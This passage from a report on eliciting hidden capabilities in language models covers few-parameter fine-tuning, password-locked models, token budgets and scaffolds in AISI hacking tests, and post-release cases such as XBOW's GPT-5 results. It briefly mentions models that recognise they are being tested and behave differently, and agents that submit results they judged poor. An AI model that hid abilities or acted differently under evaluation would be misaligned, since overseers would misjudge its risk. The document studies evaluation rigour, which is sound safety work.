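If a model already has an ability, a very small change should be enough to bring it out. Several research groups have measured how small that change can be in ordinary models with no deliberately hidden abilities.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures how much of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned version of it can be closed by training only a few of the model's parameters (its weights and other trainable numbers). Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. For instance, if the pre-trained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned one 80%, training 100 parameters could raise the score to as much as 50%. The pattern held for models of different families and sizes, including reasoning models.

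Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to adjust a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion weights by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. The model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%. Thirteen numbers cannot hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly everything the model needed must have been there already.

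The size of the gain is less certain. In a comparison across several tests, Morris and colleagues report that the same model scored 88.2% on these problems before this training, and 91.8% after they trained 13 parameters on harder ones. The two starting scores differ by almost as much as the model gained in the first experiment. Still, the harder tests showed a similar pattern. Across six tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters trained, and to 55.2% with full training, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the improvement. The researchers also mention that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems, which would make the models unusually easy to improve.

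Supervised fine-tuning on worked answers did much worse with so few parameters, reaching only 83%. Good examples were more reliable than rewards in the password experiments, but a locked model might produce almost no successes to reward. The Qwen model already solved most of the problems, so the researchers had plenty of successes to reward. A model that copies worked answers also has to learn their wording along with the method, and 13 parameters leave little room for that.

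Even a small change to the model can take a lot of work to find. Morris and colleagues went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, for a total of about 90,000 marked answers. The tester also has to choose the task, collect the problems and know the solutions.

The parameter study also lacks the known right answer that the password experiments have. Its $s_{\text{full}}$ is the score after full fine-tuning, which may have taught the model something new or missed part of what the model could do. To call the gap a latent capability, researchers need a way to distinguish bringing out an existing ability from teaching a new one.

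Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose one. They add up how much worse the model predicted each training answer, just before learning from it, than the finished model predicts new answers:

$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's surprise at the $i$-th answer, $\theta_{i-1}$ is its weights at that moment, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average surprise at answers it has not seen. Suppose two models train on the same 100 examples, and both go from 2 bits of surprise per answer to 0.5. One reaches 0.5 after a single example, so its total is 1.5 bits. The other improves steadily over all 100, so its total is about 75 bits. Both models had the same scores before and after training, but the first almost certainly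 had the ability to begin with.

To check this, the researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication, without locking it, and then trained them on a task that needed it. Models that had already been taught the skill needed about 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same contrast across a wide range of tasks, from arithmetic to reading comprehension. A single example often unlocked much of an ability that a model already had, while teaching a new one took orders of magnitude more information.

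A developer could use this measure to interpret a low score. If a handful of examples of a dangerous task raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability, and an attacker with few resources could bring it out too. But the measure requires examples of the dangerous task, and Donoway and colleagues developed it only for supervised fine-tuning, so it does not yet cover reinforcement learning. A model that is only learning how to format its answers also improves quickly at first, so the researchers advise scoring only the answer itself.

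### Planted abilities and natural ones

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways in which a planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one. These experiments therefore do not show that brief fine-tuning on a few examples will reveal everything a model can do.

A password is a simple switch, while a natural ability may depend on context in much more complicated ways. The locked models had also trained directly on strong answers to the tasks that the researchers later tested, so those answers may have been unusually easy to elicit. And because the weak models had learned from strong ones, they made some fairly good attempts that reinforcement learning could build on, while a real model might make none.

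One of their own experiments suggests that models are harder to unlock when they are trained with the lock from the start. Most of the locked models had learned their tasks first and the lock afterwards. Training with the lock from the beginning was feasible for tiny models of 18 million weights, which the researchers tested on an artificial puzzle. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. That is still a small number, but nobody has repeated the comparison with a model anywhere near the size of today's leading ones.

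In another respect, the experiments may be too hard, because a locked model has been trained to perform badly and the tester has to undo that training. An ability that nobody hid deliberately may need only a better prompt or a longer attempt. The recovery rates could therefore be too high or too low as a guide to such abilities, though the points that Greenblatt and colleagues raise make it more likely that they are too optimistic. Recent models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which weakens the results further.

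The experiments provide little evidence about abilities that depend on tools or scaffolds, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not test these. They studied whether fine-tuning recovers abilities that some prompt could have revealed. A developer could recover the hidden ability in every password test and still miss one like GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws, which a new scaffold brought out.

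In each of these experiments, the researchers also knew which task to train on. Fine-tuning is a strong check under that condition, and a developer that has good examples of a dangerous task but doesn't train on them is not using its best method. But as Redwood Research explains, fine-tuning covers one dangerous task, whereas a developer can prompt a single helpful-only version of the model about many. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model separately for each of forty dangerous tasks. If the model is also good at a forty-first, the training might happen to bring that ability out, as algebra examples brought out geometry, but nobody would see it unless somebody gave the model that task.

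## How far results move when the method of testing changes

Testers who don't know the highest score an ordinary model can reach can still test the same weights in two ways and compare the results. If a model solves 40% of a set of problems in one set-up and 65% in another, a tester who used only the first would underestimate the model's highest score by at least 25 percentage points.

The gap also depends on how bad the weaker test was. If testers allowed a model only one short answer and no tools, almost any change will improve its results. Developers usually test better than that, so the comparisons that matter most here start from tests that competent people actually run.

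### How much training a trick is worth

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests, since a five-point gain may be easy on one and nearly impossible on another. The compute-equivalent gain $C'/C$, which Davidson and colleagues introduced in 2023, expresses each improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced it.

Take Toolformer, the small model in their review that learned to use tools. It has 6.7 billion weights, and its pre-training took about $1.5\times10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and took about $3.1\times10^{23}$. Toolformer still did better on tests of factual knowledge, arithmetic and dates, so on those tests

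$$\frac{C'}{C}>\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{1.5\times10^{22}}\approx 20$$

The result is a lower bound because the small model beat the large one rather than matching it. The gain was above 7 on general question answering, where the small model was compared with a different large model. Toolformer showed no significant gain on translation, although it had a translation tool.

Most of the techniques in the review had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Some cost almost nothing to run, while others were very expensive:

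| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of each answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | above 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | the same |
| Step-by-step prompting | above 9 on many tests | none | up to 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | above 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 times |
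| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | above 67 on hard mathematics tests | about 10% | the same |

Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the individual figures. Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different families of models, so differences in data and design may explain part of the gap. Researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests on which it does well. A huge gain can also mean that ordinary training hardly helps on a test, so even a technique with a modest effect looks equal to an enormous training run. For step-by-step prompting, the figure is probably too high because the largest model in the comparison had too little training for its size. Newer models showed smaller gains.

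The measure also doesn't work for many scaffolds. A model without a web browser can't look up tomorrow's trains, so no amount of extra training equals the gain from a browser. Multiplying the gains together could overstate their combined effect, since two improvements may fix the same weakness. The review is best read as evidence that cheap improvements were common in the early years of language models. Tests on recent models are needed to show whether they still are.

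### Larger token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers measured how a larger token budget affects the performance of recent models. They tested three of Anthropic's Opus models and three models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions.

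The researchers made three changes to the usual way of testing. They raised the token limit to between 5 and 30 million per attempt. When the text grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. The model could also submit up to 999 answers, although a second model ended the attempt if several answers in a row meant the same thing.

The gains varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from submitting more than one answer |
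|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
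| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The last two columns overlap, so they can't be added. The FrontierMath result is also shaky, because the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so each is worth 8.3 points, and the gain varied widely between models.

The small gains in software depend on the starting point. For TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers measured from the top of the usual range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead, and reports that increasing to 10 million improved performance on these software tasks by about 25%. A developer that tests near the bottom of the range could therefore miss much larger gains than one that already tests near the top.

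On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. The researchers suggest three possible explanations. The models had no tools to look up facts, so more time may not have helped a model that had never learned, for example, how two drugs interact. The scaffold may also have suited the task badly, or the automatic marker may have failed to give credit for better answers.

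Larger token budgets helped much more with hacking. AISI's tests included 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All ten models tested on them were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. AISI also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens.

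AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that the model completes four times out of five. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, for example, they would double about every three months at the larger one. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both what the models could do and how fast they were improving.

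The figure of 14 hours is rough. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task in the collection takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more. For most tasks, the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon at the time of that post. AISI keeps the low limit in its regular tracking so that it can compare old and new models, and acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

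These larger tests are not very expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about \$10 on average and never more than \$60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about \$3,550 per model, which a developer can easily afford and many criminals can too.

Each further improvement takes many more tokens than the last. AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. If going from 25 to 50 million tokens adds five points, the next five points take another 50 million tokens and the five after that take 100 million. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On hard tasks, this cost per success first falls as the budget grows, then rises once the extra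 tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong, so an attacker would want to stop near the lowest point.

Older models gained less from large token budgets because they lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. According to AISI, this changed with models released since November 2025, which made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. A developer that set a sensible token limit in 2024 and kept it for two years could therefore end up underestimating what its newer models can do.

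### When the model learns that its answer is wrong

In the hacking tests, the models were always told whether they had completed the task. This could inflate scores, since a model told that its answer is wrong can try another. In the other five benchmarks, the researchers compared this feedback with a message confirming only that the model had submitted an answer.

Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where submitting more than one answer added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each was right and 9.3 when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the remaining three benchmarks, feedback had no significant effect on whether a model eventually succeeded. Feedback therefore explains much of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam but very little of the gain on FrontierMath, where the larger token budget added 11.9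 points with feedback and 11.4 without.

Even when the models got no feedback, the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, including one that the model later replaced. Marking only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was greatest on HealthBench, where the models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The 14-point gain from repeated answers may therefore overstate the practical benefit, because someone who asks a model for medical advice three times and gets one good reply still has to know which one to follow.

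AISI considers instant feedback most realistic for tasks with an outside check, such as running a program. Hacking tests can fairly include it because real attackers get the same feedback, but in a biology test it would exaggerate how much the model could help.

Results can also change when testers divide the same number of tokens differently. The researchers compared one long attempt with ten short ones that had the same total token budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. With ten short attempts, the success rate rose from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It rose by less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, because a tenth of the budget was often too little to finish a hard problem.

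Newer models tended to gain less from such fresh starts. On some benchmarks they also gained less from submitting several answers, because their first answer was more often right. So the gap between results from different testing methods does not always grow as models improve. But they do make better use of a long attempt, which a low token limit cuts short.

### Changing the scaffold

A tester can vary a token budget by changing one number, but scaffolds differ in many ways at once, so it is harder with them to tell what caused an improvement.

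Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, has the model take one action at a time and use the result to choose the next. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it starts.

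On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The choice of scaffold made little difference to GPT-5.5, whose best and worst results differed by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. A tester who used only ReAct would have put Opus about 20 points behind GPT-5.5 on the harder questions, although Opus was slightly ahead when each model had its best scaffold.

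The 28-point gap for Opus is the least certain of these results. A software fault ruined many of Opus's attempts with the two more elaborate scaffolds, and the 28-point figure leaves those attempts out. Counting them as wrong answers shrinks the gap to 14 points. If the fault occurred mostly on hard questions, leaving out the ruined attempts would make the scaffolds look better than they were.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which shared one set and gave Opus similar improvements, so much of the gap may come from the tools rather than from planning or rating. To save money, Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning, which people normally leave on for difficult work. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help most when that reasoning is off.

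Starace predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, this held for Anthropic's three models once Starace left out the faulty attempts, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most. No single scaffold was best everywhere. Starace mentions earlier work by Ndzomga, who compared 33 scaffolds and found that the models' scores moved but their ranking stayed fairly stable. A stable ranking may be enough for a customer choosing between models, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know whether a model has passed a fixed level of danger.

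METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, normally uses general scaffolds that it has not tuned for any one company's models. Some readers suspected that this made the models look weak. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR compared these scaffolds with the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built around their own models, and found much less to worry about.

Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well with Claude Code and with METR's version of ReAct. To allow for chance, METR resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did, if anything, worse with OpenAI's commercial product, Codex, than with METR's scaffold. Codex came out ahead in only 14.5% of the resamples.

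METR also checked whether it had given the commercial scaffolds too few tokens. When it raised the limit for Opus with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, its preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed. It reviewed failed attempts by hand for technical faults and corrected some in which a stray space or line break had made an otherwise correct answer wrong.

Judging by the transcripts, the commercial products may have had no advantage because people usually stay with them to answer questions, while METR's tests run with no one there. GPT-5 with Codex would finish by offering to do more work if the user wanted it, although there was no user. Opus with Claude Code sometimes made a plan, identified the result as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

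This comparison is good evidence that an independent tester with modest resources can match a company's own scaffold on programming tasks. METR accepts that better instructions might have improved the results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specially for Codex, though it doubts that version would have more than doubled the time horizon. The comparison doesn't cover scaffolds made for hacking, such as the one the security company XBOW used to improve GPT-5's results.

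If a developer kept a better scaffold (software for managing a long task) to itself, outsiders would see less of what its model can do than the developer does. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of puzzles with a standard scaffold that is the same for all companies' models, and 95% with its developer's private one.

The lower score would be fairer for comparing models, but the higher score would better indicate what this model can do. A tester who had only the standard scaffold might conclude that the model still could not solve two-fifths of the puzzles, and the developer would know that this was wrong.

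### Obstacles outside the task

Models sometimes fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. A model may be blocked by a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out automated visitors, or reach a limit on how often it can use a service. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that testers who want to know the most a model can do should help it past such obstacles, run only a few long tasks and carefully review what it did.

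Researchers asked an AI agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed human help once, avoidably, when it couldn't find login details it had stored. An automatic test would probably have recorded a failure at that point and missed nearly everything the agent could do. The experiment cost about \$1,000, of which \$25 went on writing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

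Tests that use longer projects cost more. Anthropic spent about \$20,000 on an experiment in which its models wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Nobody can repeat such experiments hundreds of times, and one success shows that a model can do a task but not how often it would succeed. A person who helps the model during a test may do part of the work, so testers have to record every intervention.

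Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if a task is precise enough for a computer to mark, a developer can train a model on it, so the model may do well on the benchmark and badly on similar work elsewhere. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attack starts with the attacker already inside. A model that completes The Last Ones might still fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion. A better scaffold can reveal more of what a model can do in a test, but a government may still not know how much damage the model could do outside it.

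### Fine-tuning an open model for the worst case

Developers have an especially strong reason to look for hidden abilities when they publish a model's weights, since anyone can then fine-tune it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make them as dangerous as it could by fine-tuning them for biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a model whose weights OpenAI had not published and which it rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The fine-tuned gpt-oss may have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open models.

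OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in this result. Still, it had more expertise than most attackers and used the method that worked best in the password experiments. The result is much stronger evidence of a limit than a failed prompt, although it covers only the fine-tuning and scaffolds that OpenAI tried.

### Compared with the next model

A ten-point gap between the results of two testing methods may be trivial or alarming. One way to judge it is by how long developers would normally take to gain as much by releasing better models. If a stronger model is due in four months anyway, a gap equal to two weeks of progress will hardly change a government's plans.

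For hacking, the gap is worth much more than that. Between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, AISI's estimate of the leading models' time horizon grew sevenfold. Before the newest models arrived, AISI had estimated that horizons at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold increase corresponds to

$$\log_2 7\times 4.7\approx 2.8\times 4.7\approx 13\text{ months}$$

of progress. Because the longest task takes only 12 hours, a safer comparison uses another model in the same research, whose horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. That is a sixfold increase, or roughly 12 months. Either way, a government that saw only the low-budget result could be about a year behind.

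Older evidence on programming points the same way. In the review by Davidson and colleagues, the scaffold with a gain above 10 let GPT-3.5 beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a set of short programming problems. On that one test, the scaffold improved results about as much as moving up a generation of models.

On recent software tasks, changing the method of testing has a small effect compared with the pace of progress. AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons in software have been doubling about every 4.2 months. METR found no clear difference between its own scaffolds and the commercial ones. It thought a specially trained model could at most roughly double the result, which would be equal to about four months of progress.

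Differences between the tests probably explain much of the contrast. METR already allowed its models 8 to 16 million tokens, whereas AISI's smaller budget was 2.5 million. Developers also work hard on their programming scaffolds because customers pay for them, and the best ideas soon spread to others. This supports the view that developers know the abilities they sell fairly well. But AISI measured its gap with a simple scaffold and more tokens, not a secret technique, and a developer could close most of it by spending a few thousand dollars more on each model.

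Even in software, some tasks are exceptions. The research group Epoch AI has a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that a recent model, using up to a billion tokens on this test, made progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. The small gains on SWE-Bench Pro are weak evidence about projects of that length.

Results can also differ as much between two saved versions of a model as between two ways of testing it. AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, including one that no earlier model had completed. This was not an elicitation gap, because the weights had changed, but a government that had recorded the first result under the model's name would still have had outdated information.

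Published research can be more than a generation out of date simply because it covers old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined more than 12,000 papers and found that the typical one tested a model 10.45 points behind the best then available on an index of general capability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart on the same index. But most papers didn't say when their tests took place, so *Frontier Lag* had to estimate the dates. Among the 746 that did, the typical lag was only 3.5 points.

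Poor elicitation can make an old model look even less capable. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine features of a test, such as the prompt and the tools, each preserve 95% of a model's performance. If the losses are independent, only $0.95^9\approx63\%$ remains, so a tester could make nine choices that each look harmless and miss more than a third of the model's performance. They warn that the real loss may be smaller, because in practice one good choice can make up for another bad one.

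### Models that outgrow the test

All these comparisons need tasks hard enough to distinguish a good result from a better one, and such tasks are running out for the strongest models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates the length of task that models complete half the time. It says it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* criticizes these measurements. In a discussion of it, a commenter writing on METR's behalf agreed that METR had too few long tasks and could no longer measure Claude Opus 4.6 accurately. In June 2026, METR published three measurements of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but did not consider them robust.

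METR's estimates were very uncertain even for models well below the ceiling of its tests. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the true value could have been anywhere from 75 to 350 minutes. Much of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models alike, so METR can compare two models or two scaffolds more precisely than it can measure either one. Such comparisons stop being useful once both succeed at nearly every task. If a model completes every long task with an ordinary scaffold, a better scaffold cannot raise its score, so the measured gap is zero even if the better scaffold would let the model finish a month-long project that nobody has yet turned into a test.

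## Abilities that outsiders found after release

Outsiders have got some surprisingly good results from models after their release. What these results show about the developer depends on what the company had claimed, what outsiders achieved, how long they took, and whether the company had really missed the ability. The last is usually the hardest to settle, because a developer that publishes a low score may know that a higher one is possible.

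### Five extra words

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested a simple form of step-by-step prompting in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step", so that it wrote out its working first. They then gave the model this working in a second prompt and asked for the final answer.

The team tried this on a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions:

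| Test | Plain question | With the five words |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| Harder school word problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic in one step (SingleEq) | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The words helped mainly with problems that take several steps. Google's PaLM model improved similarly, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith.

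Some of the gains in the study were partly due to the prompt's format. In one test, the model had to say whether a coin still showed heads after several people had or had not flipped it. Adding the five words raised its score from 12.8% to 91.4%. But changing only the phrase that asked for the final answer raised the score without those words to 53.8%, about what guessing would give. The same change raised the MultiArith score without the five words only from 17.7% to 22.7%, so format accounted for little of the arithmetic gain.

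The researchers measured the low scores themselves, so the scores don't show that OpenAI had said anything wrong in public. The discovery came about two years after the first GPT-3, but the version in the study was less than a year old, since OpenAI had trained it on data up to June 2021 and the team ran most of its tests in April and May 2022.

Some researchers already knew that GPT-3 could do arithmetic before Kojima and colleagues published their results. A fine-tuned GPT-3 with a trained checker had reached 55% on GSM8K, and other work had shown that a model does better if the prompt contains worked examples. With eight examples, the version of GPT-3 that Kojima and colleagues tested got 93.0% on MultiArith, well above its score with only the prompt "Let's think step by step." Their contribution was to show that the model needed no examples and that this one sentence worked for many kinds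 of problem. Still, a tester who only asked plain questions would have measured 18% on MultiArith, where the model could reach 93%.

Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) described a program that searched for a better sentence. The program collected examples of correct reasoning from the model and looked for an opening that made such reasoning more likely. The sentence it found raised the scores to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K, a much smaller gain than the first sentence had produced.

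### A thousand worked solutions

The next case involves fine-tuning, and it is less clear that the model already had the ability. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from 2024. Before fine-tuning, it solved eight of the 30 problems (26.7%) on AIME 2024, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students.

The team collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Thinking model write out its reasoning on each. They threw out badly formatted examples and most questions that Qwen could already answer, and ended up with 1,000 hard and varied ones. Training on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips, which would cost about \$21 at \$3 an hour per chip. After training, Qwen solved 15 of the 30 problems.

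The model solved two more problems with a trick called budget forcing. When the model tries to stop reasoning, the software prevents it and adds the word "Wait". The model then often checks its work. In one example, it had counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added word, it reread the question and found the third. Its final score was 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and 74.4% for the full o1.

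Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already reason in this way because it had seen a great deal of reasoning in pre-training, and that their examples "just" activated the ability. Two of their results fit this explanation. Their automatic marker marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the model is unlikely to have been learning mathematical facts from them. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 53.3%, only one problem more than training on 1,000.

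There is also evidence that the fine-tuning taught Qwen something new. When the team had the original model answer each problem up to 64 times and took the most common answer, it still scored lower than the fine-tuned model. That isn't decisive, because a majority vote misses correct answers that turn up only occasionally. If a model gives the right answer ten times out of 64 and the same wrong answer twenty times, the wrong answer wins the vote. But the examples came from a stronger model, which scored 60.0% on the same exam, and Qwen may have learned some methods from it as well as the habit of working at length.

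The fine-tuning probably brought out an existing ability more than it taught a new one, though a 30-problem exam is too small to settle the question. The distinction matters little to a model's owner if anyone could bring out a dangerous skill for \$21 of computing. It matters more for predicting which other abilities an attacker could get this way. If the model has to learn from a better one, the method may fail on tasks that no available model does well, much as the weaker teachers did in the password experiments.

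The choice of examples also made a large difference. When the researchers picked 1,000 examples for variety alone, the fine-tuned model scored 26.7% on the exam, the same as the original. A tester who had tried only those examples could have concluded that Qwen could do no better.

Qwen's developer was almost certainly aware of this possibility. In 2024 it had released QwQ-32B-preview, a reasoning model of the same size that scored 50.0% on the same exam, so it knew that a model this large could reason much better than Qwen2.5 did as released. Outsiders discovered how few resources they needed to achieve that improvement themselves.

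### GPT-5 in a hacking company's software

The next example, hacking, is closer to what worries governments. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (7 August 2025) reported that the main reasoning version of GPT-5 was about as good at hacking as o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges and five simulated network attacks. The model had 30 attempts at each network attack and completed none of the five without hints. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5 series did not reach the company's "High" level of cybersecurity risk.

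Eight days later, XBOW, which sells automated security testing, announced much better results. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) describes how the company put GPT-5 into its scaffold, which gives the model tools designed for language models, runs it alongside agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and directs it through a central coordinator. On XBOW's internal benchmark, the success rate rose from 55% with a mixture of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini models to 79% with GPT-5.

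XBOW then repeated a run against real systems, and the GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many targets as the old set-up in the same limited time. It was also more consistent. In a single run, it found 70% of the flaws that the old set-up had found, while the old set-up found only 23% of those that GPT-5 had found. False alarms for one type of flaw fell from 18% to none, although for another type, false findings from GPT-5 sometimes got past the software that checks them.

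Both the 55% and the 79% come from XBOW's scaffold, so the jump compares GPT-5 with other companies' models and does not measure an elicitation gap. To learn how much OpenAI's tests had missed, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same tasks with a scaffold like OpenAI's. It published no such comparison. XBOW also had a product to sell, and outsiders cannot easily check its internal benchmark.

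Even so, OpenAI probably underestimated the model somewhat. It had found GPT-5 and o3 about equal, but De Moor and Ziegler say they "didn't get much joy out of o3" in their scaffold, whereas GPT-5 was the best model they had tried. There was a hint of this difference in the system card, where Pattern Labs, an outside company that OpenAI had asked to test the model, found that GPT-5 solved several challenges that o3 could not. GPT-5 completed 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the four hard ones.

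In the card, a smaller version of GPT-5 also did better than the main one on the simulated networks. OpenAI thinks this was probably because the main version typically worked at shorter length. If so, the main version can probably do better than its test result.

OpenAI had warned in the card that its hacking results "likely represent lower bounds" and that better scaffolds could raise them substantially. De Moor and Ziegler quote this warning and say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment. They did not test whether GPT-5 would reach the "High" level in their scaffold. So OpenAI seems to have missed part of what GPT-5 could do, but nobody has shown how large that part was or that it would have changed the risk rating.

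OpenAI also stated in the card that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve GPT-5's performance. It said this to support METR's separate tests of how well the model worked on its own. The statement could be true even if somebody outside the company had a much better scaffold.

### Several models on one puzzle

A single researcher with no laboratory behind him produced a similarly striking result on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that his system solved 72.9% of the puzzles in the non-public test set. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran the evaluation. By Land's account, the best models on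 their own were GPT-5.2 Pro with 54.2% and Gemini 3 Pro with 54.0%.

Land's system produces up to 29 candidate answers to a puzzle, some by reasoning in words, some by looking at an image of the grid, and some by writing code. Three model judges, working in parallel, each read all the candidates' reasoning together and give two points to the answer they rate most convincing and one point to the next. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the test allows two guesses. Each puzzle cost \$38.99 on average.

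The judges matter because the right answer is often in the minority. On the public puzzles, where Land could examine the results, using judges to choose answers solved seven more puzzles than choosing the most common answer would have. Giving the models detailed instructions, or asking them to refine earlier answers, made the candidate answers more alike and lowered the score.

Land put the final version together in December 2025, as the newest models became available, and published it in February. OpenAI and Google had hardly made a mistake by listing lower scores for their models working alone. His result also differs from an elicitation gap because the system combines several models. If two models each solve 54% of the puzzles and their failures are unrelated, at least one of them solves

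$$1-(1-0.54)^2\approx 79\%$$

A system that could always recognise the right answer would then score 79%, even though neither model had improved. The real figure would be lower because both models tend to fail on the same hard puzzles. Much of Land's gain could still have come from choosing well among answers the models could already produce.

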